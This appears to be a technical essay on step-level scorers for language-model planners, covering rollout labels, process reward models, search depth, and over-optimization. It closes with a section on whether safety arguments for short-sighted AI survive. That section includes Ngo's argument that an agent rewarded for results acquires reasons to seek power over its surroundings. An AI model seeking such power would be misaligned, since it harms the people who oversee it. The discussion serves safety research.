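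Hard labels average out to a different quantity. If one rollout succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of eight succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^8.$$

Steps A, B and C in the bug-fixing example had success probabilities of 0.15, 0.60 and 0.35. An exact scorer trained on hard labels would give them 0.73, 0.999 and 0.97. The order stays the same, but B's lead over C shrinks from 0.25 to about 0.03, and ordinary errors in the scorer could easily reverse it. As the number of rollouts grows, the hard label approaches 1 for every step from which the completer has any chance of succeeding.

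Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they compared automatic labels with hand labels for 160 steps. Hard labels from four rollouts were 86% accurate, but accuracy fell with more rollouts, apparently because more bad steps got a lucky continuation. Soft labels moved closer to the human labels with more rollouts. They trained on hard labels anyway, because these fit easily into standard language-model training, and they found no substantial difference between scorers trained on hard and soft labels.

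The completer had 7 billion parameters, but some of the solutions the scorer later ranked came from models with 67 and 70 billion. A scorer trained this way predicts how well the small model would do from each step. It may reject a step that only a stronger model could build on, much as the depth-one planner rejected step Y in the ten-step example.

Wang and colleagues call their model a *process reward model*, the usual name for a model that scores individual steps. All its labels come from final answers, although the name suggests that it judges the reasoning. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) likewise notes that such Monte Carlo labels, which are estimated from random samples, remain "anchored to the final target".

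### Labels for correct steps

Lightman and colleagues also call their model a process reward model, but its horizon is very different. Human labelers read math solutions line by line and produced about 800,000 labels. They labeled a step *neutral* if it was correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, *positive* if it also made progress towards the solution, and *negative* otherwise. For most of the project, labeling stopped at the first negative step, so later steps had no effect on the labels.

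Two kinds of step show how these labels differ from rollout labels. A line that restates the equation is correct but useless, so the labeler marks it neutral, and a rollout label stays about the same as before the step. A line that claims $7\times 8=54$ is wrong, so the labeler marks it negative. But if seven of eight rollouts correct the error and reach the right answer, the soft label is 0.875. A planner guided by correctness would thus let a harmless slip rule out a promising attempt that a planner guided by outcomes would keep.

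Correct but useless steps are a practical problem for a shallow planner. Early in the project, labelers judged several alternatives for each next step, and the solution continued from a positive one, or from a neutral one if none was positive. This amounted to a depth-one search with a person as leaf evaluator, and it often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made no progress. The final scorer was no better protected against this, because the best-performing scoring method counted neutral steps as positive and multiplied the probabilities, so a correct but useless step barely lowers a solution's score.

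This did no harm in the published tests, where the scorer ranked finished solutions. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems from the MATH benchmark and clearly beat the outcome-trained model. But ranking finished solutions requires no prediction of later steps, so the result does not show that correctness labels are better for choosing the next step.

Yu and colleagues tested that choice in the Game of 24, where a valid step can make 24 unreachable. With 6, 6, 6 and 6, for example, $6\div 6=1$ is correct arithmetic, but the remaining 1, 6 and 6 cannot make 24. They compared three scorers trained on the same attempts with different labels. Each scorer guided a planner that drafted 20 candidate steps and kept one.

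| Label for each step | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Final result of the attempt | 76.7% |
| Whether the step lies on any solution of the puzzle | 72.7% |
| Whether the step is valid arithmetic | 6.0% |

With validity labels, the planner did worse than the language model without any scorer. The solution-based labels came from a program that lists every solution to a puzzle, so they record whether success is still possible, which here is the optimal value. The order of the top two label types depended on how many candidates the planner kept. When it kept two instead of one, the solution-based labels did better, 78.7% to 76.0%. An attempt in this game takes about four steps, so the scorer had to predict only two or three steps ahead.

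Foresight mattered much less in GSM8K. Labels for valid steps and labels for steps that were also helpful agreed 98.6% of the time in GSM8K, compared with 56.9% in the Game of 24. With 20 candidates and one kept, the validity scorer did better, by 66.8% to 55.9%, and with 100 candidates the two scorers did about equally well. Yu and colleagues suggest that detailed labels make better use of a small dataset. A scorer that rates only the current step can therefore guide a planner well in tasks where almost every valid step leads to the right answer.

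A larger comparison supports the view that the two kinds of label measure different things. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) trained one scorer on rollout labels, one on a language model's verdicts and one on human labels. The rollout-trained scorer was best at choosing among eight finished solutions, though it beat the scorer trained on human labels by only a point. It was worst at finding errors, as tested by ProcessBench, where the scorer trained on human labels was best.

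Some step labels contain a forecast. *AutoPRM* (2024) follows an older definition that also counts a step as an error if the correct solution can't be reached without revising it, so the annotator has to think about what could follow. The rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025), by contrast, accepts a step as good even if it eventually leads in the wrong direction, as long as the approach was logical. Labels from automated proof tools contain no forecast. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) turns each step into a separate logical claim and has a solver check whether it is valid.

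Usefulness is also hard to forecast consistently. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes systems that search for documents before they answer. A language model labeled the steps, and an audit compared its labels with a frontier model's, using a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps, which were judged on whether they added useful new information. Reasoning steps made up just a tenth of the audit, but the low score is a reason to measure agreement before relying on such labels for foresight.

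### Scorers for agents

For an agent that uses websites or tools, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes, the correctness of a single action is not clear-cut, and developers have to estimate it from eventual outcomes. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, give the example of an agent that clicks the wrong button and then immediately goes back. They score actions by *promise* and *progress*. Promise is the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the expected final result after taking action $a$. Progress is the *advantage*,

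$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s),$$

which measures how much better the action is than what the policy would do on average from the same point.

The motivating example for progress is an agent that must log in before it can post a comment. Opening the login page takes the agent away from the page with the comment box, but the task requires it. A scorer that measured closeness to the comment box would penalize this step. Exact promise scores would not penalize it, because an agent that logs in is more likely to post the comment than one that does not.

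Promise and progress also rank the candidates for a single next step identically, because $V^\pi(s)$ is the same for all of them. In *AgentPRM*, the distinction affects only the training. The model outputs one score for promise, and an extra loss term trains the *change* in that score between steps to match the change in the labels. Removing this term lowered performance in every sampling setup tested.

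Their labels need no extra rollouts. The label for the last step is the actual result of the attempt. The label for an earlier step is the scorer's previous prediction for that step plus the later changes in its predictions, with weight $(\gamma\lambda)^k$ for a change $k$ steps later. This is *temporal-difference learning*, which trains a scorer on its own later predictions as well as on final results. The authors set $\lambda$ to 0.95 and call it a discount factor. If $\gamma$ is 1, a change twenty steps later has a weight of 0.36, but with enough training the early scores still reflect final success, because the predictions in between are also trained on the end of the attempt. In this method $\lambda$ mainly affects how quickly and reliably that happens, and only a $\gamma$ below 1 makes a distant success count for less.

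*AgentPRM* tested its scorer in WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent had at most six rounds to find and buy a product. The search used a 3-billion-parameter model, kept eight partial attempts at a time, and drafted eight new actions from each. The success rate was 76.0% with this scorer, 54.5% with a scorer trained on copied final results, and 57.0% with an outcome reward model for whole attempts. All three learned from results at the end of the episode, so the gap of about 20 points cannot come from a longer evaluation horizon. It more likely comes from better estimates of the same quantity.

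A scorer trained only on finished attempts has labels for the final result, but its training doesn't determine what it should output for a partial attempt. In the same experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, success with the outcome reward model fell from 19.5% to 8.0% as the search became wider, while success with copied labels rose from 30.0% to 57.5%. The larger model showed no such difference, so some scorers apparently generalize to partial attempts without training on them. If a planner's scorer is called an "outcome reward model", a developer should check whether it was trained on partial attempts.

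### Foresight stored in a policy

Outcome training can also put foresight into the policy itself. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, show how to extract a score for each step by comparing a model trained by reinforcement learning with its *reference model*, usually the same model before that training. They start from the penalized objective described earlier, reward minus $\beta$ times the drift from the reference model. The policy that maximizes it has the form

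$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta},$$

where $Q^*$ and $V^*$ are optimal values for the penalized objective. Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s).$$

The right-hand side is the optimal advantage of the step. The authors call this log ratio the *progress advantage*. Anyone with both models can compute it from the models' probabilities, without labels or rollouts. The result also holds when tools or users respond unpredictably, because $Q^*$ already averages over their responses.

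In the ten-step example, suppose the original model starts with the routine patch X 80% of the time and the history search Y 20% of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The penalized optimal value is 0.50 after X and 0.79 after Y. By the formula, the fully trained policy starts with Y 82% of the time, and the progress advantage is $+0.14$ for Y and $-0.15$ for X.

When this policy writes its first step, it drafts no alternatives, examines no follow-ups and consults no scorer. It prefers Y because training raised the probability of first steps that led to passing tests ten steps later. Its search depth is zero, and its choice still depends on a distant result. The same applies to the policy that drafts candidates for a shallow planner, so a planner can favor steps with good long-term results even if its leaf evaluator checks only whether each step is valid. (The shift in probabilities does not reveal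 whether the model represents those later events internally.)

With a heavier penalty of $\beta=0.3$, the trained policy would start with Y only 26% of the time, up from 20%. That increase would still give Y the higher score, even though someone who saw only the policy's usual choices would conclude that it had learned little.

Oh and colleagues tested the score mainly on finished attempts. Using it to choose among eight attempts raised Qwen3.5-9B's average success rate across four agent benchmarks to 62.1%, from 54.7% for an average attempt. They chose how to combine token scores separately for each task, which inflates the figures somewhat, but they report that one fixed method also beat the alternatives.

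Adding up the progress advantages along a partial attempt ranks the leaves of a search tree correctly if the result of every step is certain and reward comes only at the end, because the sum then equals the change in optimal value since the start. When tools are unpredictable, the sum leaves out the effect of luck. An agent whose tool call happened to fail gets the same credit as one whose identical call worked, even though the first agent's prospects are now worse.

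The derivation also assumes that the trained model is close to optimal for its objective. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can barely test this for public models, whose developers rarely publish full training details or intermediate versions. To measure the effect of using the wrong reference model, they trained a small model on the puzzle game Sokoban and used the score to pick one of 128 attempts. With the true reference model, this method picked a successful attempt for all 64 starting positions. With a related base model instead, it beat random choice by only 4.1 percentage points. The progress advantage looks as far ahead as the rewards used in the reinforcement learning did, so its evaluation horizon is also uncertain for most public models, whose rewards are not known in detail.

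### Asking a model how likely success is

Many planners have no trained scorer and instead prompt a language model to rate each leaf. The wording of the prompt then takes the place of the training label. A planner can prompt the model to judge whether the last step is correct or to estimate how likely the attempt is to succeed. Even when prompted for the likelihood of success, the model may only judge the last step, since nothing in its instructions forces the number to match a success rate. The prompt also rarely specifies who will continue the attempt, so the model has to assume how capable that agent is.

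The accuracy of such forecasts can vary widely between very similar tasks. Oh and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 predict success in simulated customer-service conversations by four different agents. They measured how often a random success got a higher score than a random failure, which would be 50% for guessing. Claude's results ranged from 66% to 90% in a retail setting and from 52% to 73% in an airline setting. The progress advantage did better than Claude for three of the four agents in the airline setting and worse for three of the four in retail.

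In *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search*, Mendes and Ritter (2025) used prompted judges in WebShop with a one-step search that always took the highest-rated action. GPT-3.5-turbo proposed the actions for both judges, and the success rate was 26.4% with a small Llama model as the judge and 40.6% with GPT-4o.

They then trained the small judge without any outcome labels. Its target for a position was

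$$y(s)=\gamma\max_{a}\hat V(s'),$$

where $\hat V$ is the judge's current score and $s'$ the position after one of the proposed actions. The judge also learned to describe the best next action and its likely result before giving a number. One round of this training raised the success rate from 26.4% to 36.6%. Each round extends the judge's horizon by one step and moves its scores towards optimal values, because the target assumes that the planner will take the best action on offer. But no final result ever enters the training, so a judge that misunderstands what counts as success will pass its mistake back to earlier positions. Further rounds brought no improvement in WebShop, which the authors attribute to the difficulty of simulating more than one step ahead there.

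### What each label source implies

A reach of "end of episode" in the table is also an upper limit. If a repair passes the tests and breaks something a month later, the outcome labels in the training data don't change. For forecasts by people or prompted models, including an overseer's approval, the limit is the forecaster's foresight.

| Label source | What the score predicts | Whose continuation it assumes | How far it reaches |
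|---|---|---|---|
| Final result copied to every partial attempt | Probability of success | The policy that wrote the training attempts | End of episode |
| Final result, finished attempts only | Success of a finished attempt; undefined halfway | None | End of episode, if it extends to partial attempts at all |
| Soft rollout label | Probability of success | The completer | End of episode |
| Hard rollout label | Chance that at least one of several rollouts succeeds | The completer, with several tries | End of episode |
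| List of all solutions | Whether success is still possible | A perfect solver | End of episode |
| Temporal-difference labels, as in *AgentPRM* | Expected final result | The policy that wrote the training attempts | End of episode, with less weight on late results if $\gamma$ is below 1 |
| Trained policy compared with its reference model | Advantage of a step under the penalized objective | The best policy for that objective | As far as the training rewards did |
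| Human or formal check of correctness | Whether the step is valid | None | The step itself |
| Human label that includes progress or reachability | Whether the step seems to help | Whatever the labeler imagines | As far as the labeler thinks ahead |
| Prompted judge asked about success | The model's guess at the chance of success | An agent of unstated ability | As far as the model can foresee |
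| Judge retrained on its own one-step lookahead | Discounted score of the best next position | The best proposed action, then the judge's earlier assumption | One step further per round |

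## Testing a planner's foresight by experiment

A scorer's training labels indicate what it should have learned to predict, but not whether it learned this or whether the planner's choices depend on it. A developer can test this by giving a step a consequence that occurs beyond the end of the search tree and checking whether this changes the planner's choice.

### A consequence beyond the edge of the tree

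Suppose the bug-fixing agent can repair the upload crash either by changing one line in a shared configuration file, which is quick, or by rewriting part of the upload module, which is slower and more likely to go wrong. The developer prepares two versions of the task. In both, the agent has already opened the project's documentation, which includes a note that the final test run first restores one file from a backup. That file is an unrelated one in version 1 and the configuration file in version 2, so in version 2 the quick repair works for the next ten steps but is undone just before the tests that decide success.

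The developer first runs rollouts from both steps to confirm that the best choice differs between the two versions. In an invented example, the quick repair succeeds 80% of the time in version 1 but only 10% in version 2, where the agent only occasionally notices the problem in time. The module rewrite succeeds 60% of the time in both. A depth-one planner that accounts for the final test run should choose the quick repair in version 1 and the rewrite in version 2.

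Because the two versions differ only in a file name, there are few other explanations for a change in the planner's choice. The developer can also swap one unrelated file name for another to measure how often choices change by chance. The documentation's wording also matters, because if it *forbade* changes to the configuration file, a scorer that only checks whether steps follow the rules would reject the quick repair without forecasting anything.

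The planner should choose from the same list of candidates in both versions. Otherwise the language model that drafts the steps might leave out the quick repair in version 2, and the planner would pass the test even with a short-sighted evaluator. Once the evaluator has passed with this fixed list, the developer can test the whole system by letting the language model draft the steps.

A planner that chooses the same step in both versions may be short-sighted, or its scorer may have misread the documentation. Moving the restore to immediately after the edit helps distinguish the two. If the scorer reacts to an immediate restore but not to one ten steps later, the delay is the problem. If it reacts to neither, it has probably misread the documentation. Testing intermediate delays shows where the restore's influence on the score fades. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, the gap of 0.5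 between the two steps in version 2 shrinks to about 0.17 after ten steps.

### Finding where the foresight comes from

If a planner passes this test, something in it responds to late consequences. The developer can change one part at a time to find out what.

A developer can test how much a planner's foresight depends on its leaf scorer by swapping the scorer while keeping the search depth and candidates fixed. Success rates alone are poor evidence, because one scorer may simply be more accurate than another. To separate accuracy from foresight, the developer can compare the scorers on tasks where the step that looks best now is also best in the long run, and on tasks where it is not. An accurate but short-sighted scorer does well on the first kind and badly on the second.

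Varying the search depth while keeping the evaluator fixed shows how much the planner gains from searching further ahead. A deeper search can solve more tasks because it lets the planner optimize several choices together, so an improvement does not prove that the shallow planner ignored the future. A deeper tree also usually has more leaves, and they are closer to the end of the attempt, where success is easier to predict. The developer should at least keep the number of scored leaves the same.

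For the last comparison, the developer trains copies of one scorer on the same attempts but with labels that stop at different points, so that some labels record only what has happened a few steps later. In bug fixing, the final reward would be useless as an early label because it would nearly always be zero, but the developer can use the share of tests that pass five steps after the edit. In version 2, the quick repair gets a high label on this measure and a low label for final success. Labels with an early cutoff are often easier to predict, so the developer should check how accurately each copy predicts its own labels before comparing their choices. The scorers may also have information about late consequences from pretraining rather than from the labels.

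The table gives the choices to expect if each scorer predicts its labels well.

| Planner | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Depth one, trained on final success | Quick repair | Module rewrite |
| Depth one, trained on tests passing five steps later | Quick repair | Quick repair |
| Depth one, trained on whether the step is valid | No clear preference | No clear preference |
| Depth twelve, trained on tests passing five steps later | Quick repair | Module rewrite |

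A planner that matched the first row would be far-sighted because of its scores. In the last row, the tree extends past the restore, so the planner does not need a far-sighted scorer.

### Published comparisons of evaluators

Researchers have swapped leaf evaluators while keeping the search the same, but mostly to raise success rates. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) built a planner for web tasks such as finding a product or a particular post. It tries actions on working copies of websites and backtracks by resetting the site and repeating its earlier actions. The evaluator is a prompted model that classifies each state as a success (1), a failure (0), or not yet a success but on track (0.5). The planner averages these values over 20 samples.

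One experiment compared several evaluators for the same GPT-4o agent on 200 tasks from VisualWebArena, a benchmark that requires agents to understand images as well as text. The search went up to five steps deep, with five candidates per step and at most 20 states examined before each decision.

| Leaf evaluator | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None (no search) | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, no averaging | 28.5% |
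| LLaVA, average of 20 samples | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o, average of 5 samples | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, average of 20 samples | 37.0% |
| The benchmark's own success check | 43.5% |

GPT-4o is now an old model, but the differences within the table are still informative. The rise from 30.0% to 37.0% could partly reflect better input, because GPT-4o received screenshots of the whole attempt while LLaVA received only the latest screenshot. Chance could also account for much of the rise, since the difference is 14 tasks, or about 1.5 standard errors if the two runs are treated as independent samples.

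The best evaluator in the table, the benchmark's success check, has no foresight. It returns 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise, with no credit for being on track. It can still guide the search because the agent takes at most five actions and the tree is five steps deep, so the search can reach the end of an attempt. We therefore learn about the evaluators' accuracy from the table, but hardly anything about how far ahead they look.

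A shallower search relies more on its scores. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, used *beam search*, which keeps several partial solutions at once. At width $k$, the planner drafts $k$ next steps for each of $k$ partial solutions, scores all $k^2$ results, and keeps the best $k$. It looks only one step ahead at a time, in solutions of up to 24 steps. They compared two scorers with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. The first scorer was *perplexity*, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, and which each model computed for its own solutions. The second was the Math-Shepherd scorer.

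| Model | Perplexity, width 1 to 4 | Math-Shepherd, width 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71.3% → 71.4% | 71.7% → 75.1% |
| Llama | 59.7% → 54.3% | 59.2% → 65.4% |
| Mistral | 42.4% → 38.5% | 42.3% → 51.2% |

Dalal and colleagues describe Math-Shepherd's outputs as probabilities that a step is correct, but its training labels came from rollouts to the final answer, so its scores should also reflect later steps. Perplexity measures only how predictable the text so far is. The results are what one would expect if far-sighted scores make shallow search useful. Dalal and colleagues instead attribute them to how noisy the scores are. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because the scorers differ in both foresight and noise.

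The Game of 24 experiment by Yu and colleagues comes closer to isolating foresight, because its scorers differed only in their labels.

### Published comparisons of search depth

Koh and colleagues also varied the depth of their search, using GPT-4o to score the states. Without search, the agent solved 24.5% of the tasks. With five candidates per step, it solved 32.0% at depth one, 35.0% at depth two, 35.5% at depth three and 37.0% at depth five. The first step of search added 7.5 percentage points, and the next four together added 5.

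Some or all of those 5 points may come from scoring more states. At depth one, the planner could examine only the current state and five successors, while the deeper searches could examine up to 20 states. When Koh and colleagues limited the depth-five search to five states, about as many as at depth one, it solved 32.0% of the tasks, the same as depth one. The limit of five actions also put many long tasks out of reach, for which foresight should matter most.

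Zhou and colleagues tested depth on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. Performance dropped only slightly when they reduced the maximum depth from seven steps to four, since most of the questions take four steps or fewer and the extra steps rarely helped. The result is also weak evidence about foresight because their search runs each attempt to its end, so the depth limit shortens the attempts themselves as well as how far ahead the planner can see. Removing the language model's scores had a much larger effect, lowering the share of exact answers from 0.63 to 0.37.

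### Traps for greedy planners

The most direct evidence on short-sighted choices comes from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*. They argue that step-by-step reasoning is greedy, picking whatever looks best locally, and they prove that a greedy procedure can lose by any amount.

The proof starts with a scorer that prefers step $a$ to step $b$ at some point. It then constructs an environment where $a$ leads to a dead end with no reward and $b$ leads to a reward of $M$ one step later. The greedy agent takes $a$ and gets nothing, while the best possible agent gets $M$, which can be arbitrarily large. Keeping several partial attempts does not help, because the environment can contain enough attractive dead ends to crowd out $b$. Looking ahead helps because the planner in the proof adds up the rewards of two steps and so finds $M$.

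The proof fixes the scores first and then builds an environment where they are wrong. Wang and colleagues state that they do not assume the scores estimate future reward. Outcome training instead fits the scores to the environment. In the proof's environment, attempts that began with $b$ would end with $M$ and attempts that began with $a$ would end with nothing, so training would raise $b$'s score above $a$'s. The theorem is a sound warning about scores based only on the current step, but it does not apply to a depth-one planner with accurate outcome-trained scores.

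The same is true of their result for deeper search. For a planner that adds up the rewards of the next $k$ steps and gives the leaves no score, they place a reward $R_{\max}$ just past the edge of the tree, again and again. The planner cannot tell the good path from the bad one and settles the tie by a misleading local score. In an episode of $H$ steps it loses at least

$$R_{\max}\left\lfloor\frac{H-1}{k+1}\right\rfloor,$$

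where the brackets mean rounding down. With 21 steps and a depth of three, the loss is five rewards. An accurate leaf score would include the reward just past the edge, and the loss would be zero.

The experiments use questions that an agent answers by following links in a database of facts. The part of the database the agent sees always contains a path to the answer. The researchers looked for *myopic traps*, which are first steps with a high local score that make the answer unreachable or much more distant. A better first step was always available. They compared a greedy planner, a beam search that keeps eight partial paths, a two-step lookahead, and their own method, FLARE. FLARE simulates paths of up to three steps, has a language model score whole paths by comparing them, and uses the results to update the value of the first step. It plans again after each action.

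| Planner | Falls into a trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Recovers after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Two-step lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

The widest of the short-sighted searches fell into the most traps, presumably because it ranks paths by the same local scores that make the traps attractive. The planners performed about equally well when the researchers forced a good first step, and all failed when the researchers forced a trap, so the first choice accounted for most of the difference between them. FLARE also answered more questions correctly. On ComplexWebQuestions, the dataset with the most complex questions in the main diagnosis, its accuracy averaged 71.8% across models and agent designs, compared with 59.8% for the greedy planner and 66.5% for lookahead.

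FLARE differs from the greedy planner in both its depth and its scorer, so these results do not show how much each contributed. Most of the questions also take only one to four links, so a search of two or three steps often reaches the answer or comes close. The traps test whether a planner accounts for consequences *inside* its tree. None of the four planners had a scorer trained on final results.

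In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, adding FLARE to a standard agent raised its success rate from 61.3% to 77.8%. A policy trained by reinforcement learning, which Wang and colleagues say has only partial lookahead, reached 77.4%. Outcome training may therefore provide much of the benefit of explicit planning, though the two results may come from different underlying models.

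### What nobody has yet measured

No published experiment seems to test directly whether a shallow planner with an outcome-trained evaluator responds to consequences beyond its search tree. The web experiments did not separate foresight from accuracy, the trap experiments had no outcome-trained scorer, and the Game of 24 is short. Zainullina and colleagues varied the discount factor on real software tasks, which resembles a gradual label cutoff, but they measured success rates and not whether particular late events changed particular choices.

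*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) uses "myopic" to describe a measured result. The researchers reconstructed the trees of moves that language models consider in their written reasoning about a game, then predicted each model's move from either the full tree or the positions one move ahead. The positions one move ahead gave better predictions for every language model, and when the researchers fitted a discount factor to the tree, it was near zero. In earlier work on human players, the full tree had predicted moves better.

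The finding shows that the models made little use of the deeper moves they had written down. They may still have taken the future into account, because their assessment of a position one move ahead could reflect what usually follows. The fitted discount factor describes how much weight deeper parts of the written tree received, not how heavily training discounted later rewards. The study also found that performance depended on how many candidate moves a model considered rather than how deeply it searched, although considering more candidates has its own drawback for a planner with an outcome-trained scorer.

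### How search favors overrated leaves

Suppose a planner compares 20 steps that are all equally good, each with a true success rate of 0.50. The scorer is right on average, but its scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The planner picks the highest score. The largest of 20 such errors averages 1.87 standard deviations, so the winning step appears to have a success rate of about 0.69 and is overrated by about 0.19. With four candidates the average overrating is 0.10, and with 100 it is 0.25. For large numbers of candidates $n$, the overrating grows roughly as

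$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors.

When all the steps are equally good, picking an overrated one leads the planner to overestimate its success rate but doesn't lower the actual rate. The actual rate suffers when some candidates are easier to misjudge than others. Suppose the language model's most obvious proposal has a true success rate of 0.60, which the scorer estimates exactly. The other proposals are unusual steps with a true rate of 0.45 and the same errors as before. With four unusual steps in the pool, at least one outscores the obvious step 24% of the time. With 19, this happens 73% of the time, and the chosen step's average success rate falls from 0.56 to 0.49, even though the scorer is unbiased for every step.

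Dalal and colleagues give a formula for the largest useful pool. If the correct step is better than the rest by $\Delta$, they predict that search stops helping beyond

$$\hat n = 1+e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}$$

candidates. A gap equal to the noise gives a limit of two or three candidates, and a gap of three times the noise gives about 90. Better scores therefore pay off far more than wider search.

The formula is not an exact limit, because it assumes that the pool contains exactly one correct step, however large the pool becomes. When the gap is twice the noise, the correct step beats a single wrong one 92% of the time and beats 19 wrong ones only 56% of the time, but a random pick from those 20 would be right just 5% of the time. If larger pools also contain more correct steps, and the errors are independent and equally large for all steps, choosing the highest score works better as the pool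 grows. A decline requires another cause, such as larger errors for bad steps or a scorer that systematically prefers them. Perplexity may well prefer bad steps in this way, since a fluent wrong answer can be less surprising than an awkward correct one.

### Signs of over-optimization in practice

Dalal and colleagues looked for such cases in their results for high-school biology, where Mistral solved 63.0% of the questions without search and 59.7% with perplexity-guided search at width four. In one question, the planner chose a wrong partial solution over the correct one because the wrong one's score was 0.009 higher. The top two scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44.3% of 2,770 selections. They also report 25 questions that the model answered correctly without search and incorrectly with it, and the wrong answer had the higher score in all of them. A search that selects by score will usually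 end up with higher scores whether or not the answers are right, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. The declines for Llama and Mistral in the full experiment are also smaller than two standard errors.

Evidence from other searches supports the same conclusion. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) reports that an AlphaZero-style search became less accurate on GSM8K and the Game of 24 when it ran more than a moderate number of simulations, even though it explored more of the tree. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Cinquin and colleagues in which tree search guided by step scores did worse than sampling several complete solutions and choosing the best. The gap grew with search depth and was larger on problems unlike the scorer's training data.

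Choosing among complete solutions can go wrong only once, but a step-by-step search can go wrong at every step because it discards partial solutions without completing them. Joo and Klabjan analyse this problem for a planner that keeps only the top-scoring partial solution. The planner makes a fatal choice whenever a candidate that can no longer succeed outscores every candidate that still could. They assume that scoring errors are largest early on, when the final answer is still far away. If so, the scores a far-sighted planner depends on most are also its least reliable.

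### What reduces the problem

The simplest remedy is to make each score less noisy. Averaging the scores of four scorers with independent errors halves the noise and cuts the average overrating among 20 equal candidates from 0.19 to 0.09. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (2025) combines several scorers this way. Less noise probably also explains the rise from 28.5% to 37.0% in the web experiment when GPT-4o's judgments were averaged over 20 samples. Averaging does not remove errors that all the scorers or samples share.

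*Don't Get Lost in the Trees* also merges partial solutions that differ only in wording. This saves computation and should reduce overrating. If 20 candidates are five ideas worded four ways each, every idea gets four chances to be scored too high by luck.

Joo and Klabjan reason that a scorer is likely to make similar errors on similar partial solutions, so their planner keeps a varied set of candidates by balancing high scores against similarity. It needs no retraining, and they report average improvements of 17% to 35% over ordinary search guided by the same scores, with the best result in 14 of 16 settings. The rule for distributing search effort can also matter. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* replaced AlphaZero's rule with one that samples a set of candidates and repeatedly drops the weaker half. Accuracy then kept rising with more simulations, using the same model and scorer.

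Dalal and colleagues suggest subtracting the expected overrating from the winning score, but have not tested this. Subtracting the same amount from every candidate's score in a pool would not change which candidate wins. The correction could still help a planner that compares winners from pools of different sizes, or one that stops searching once a score passes a threshold.

Unlike these methods, reliable checks of finished work give the planner feedback on whether its predictions came true. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) finds that search helps most where such checks exist, as in mathematics with checkable answers and programs with unit tests. It warns that more search can make results worse when scores correlate only weakly with final correctness. Developers can also retrain the scorer on the attempts that search selects, but this takes more resources and often requires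 known answers.

A depth-one planner with an outcome-trained scorer chooses the step with the highest predicted success, so the more candidates it compares, the more likely it is to choose one the scorer has overrated. Developers can test for this by running the same tasks with, say, one, four and 20 candidates per step, and recording both the average score of the chosen steps and the share of attempts that succeed. Some overrating is normal, but if the scores keep rising while the success rate stays flat or falls, the planner has begun to select for the scorer's mistakes, including its mistakes about the distant future.

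## Which safety arguments for short-sighted AI survive

Any safety argument based on inferring short-sighted behaviour from a shallow search fails when the scorer is trained on outcomes. For example, the bug-fixing planner examines one step at a time but still chooses the script whose benefits come much later.

Most published arguments for short-sighted AI depend on how developers reward a model in training or on the model's own goals, not on search depth. An outcome-trained scorer undermines some of these arguments and leaves others intact.

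### Feedback that predicts consequences

In 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued that myopic training makes AI harder to develop and has no clear safety benefit. A model trained this way learns only from the immediate score of each step. It can't learn from later rewards which steps were useful, so whoever gives the scores has to know already. Ngo contrasted this with DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, which learns which moves helped from the result of each game, something a simple program can determine. A supervisor who had to rate every move in advance would need to understand its advantages, which Ngo thought would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades.

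If the supervisor does predict consequences well, Ngo argued, little remains of the difference from ordinary reinforcement learning. Let $M(s,a)$ be the supervisor's approval of step $a$ at position $s$. If it equals the optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$ for some reward function, a model that learns from immediate approval and a model that learns from the reward will come to prefer the same steps. The conversion also works in reverse. For any approval function, the reward

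$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

makes the same steps optimal. This is Bellman's equation solved for the reward.

Ngo gave the example of an agent that gets a reward for each berry it collects. It has reason to acquire anything that helps it collect more, including power over its surroundings. If a supervisor instead approves of each action according to how many berries they expect it to lead to, and those predictions are right, the agent learns to take the same actions.

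A leaf evaluator trained on final results works like Ngo's supervisor, since it scores the current step by predicting the final result. Training a language model on such scores one step at a time, with $\gamma=0$, would be myopic by the usual definition, but it would still push the model towards steps that lead to good results at the end of the episode.

Whether approval is dangerous depends on how the supervisor arrives at it. The equivalence alone does not show danger, because it holds for every approval function, even one that assigns random numbers, and nobody expects an agent that follows random numbers to seek power.

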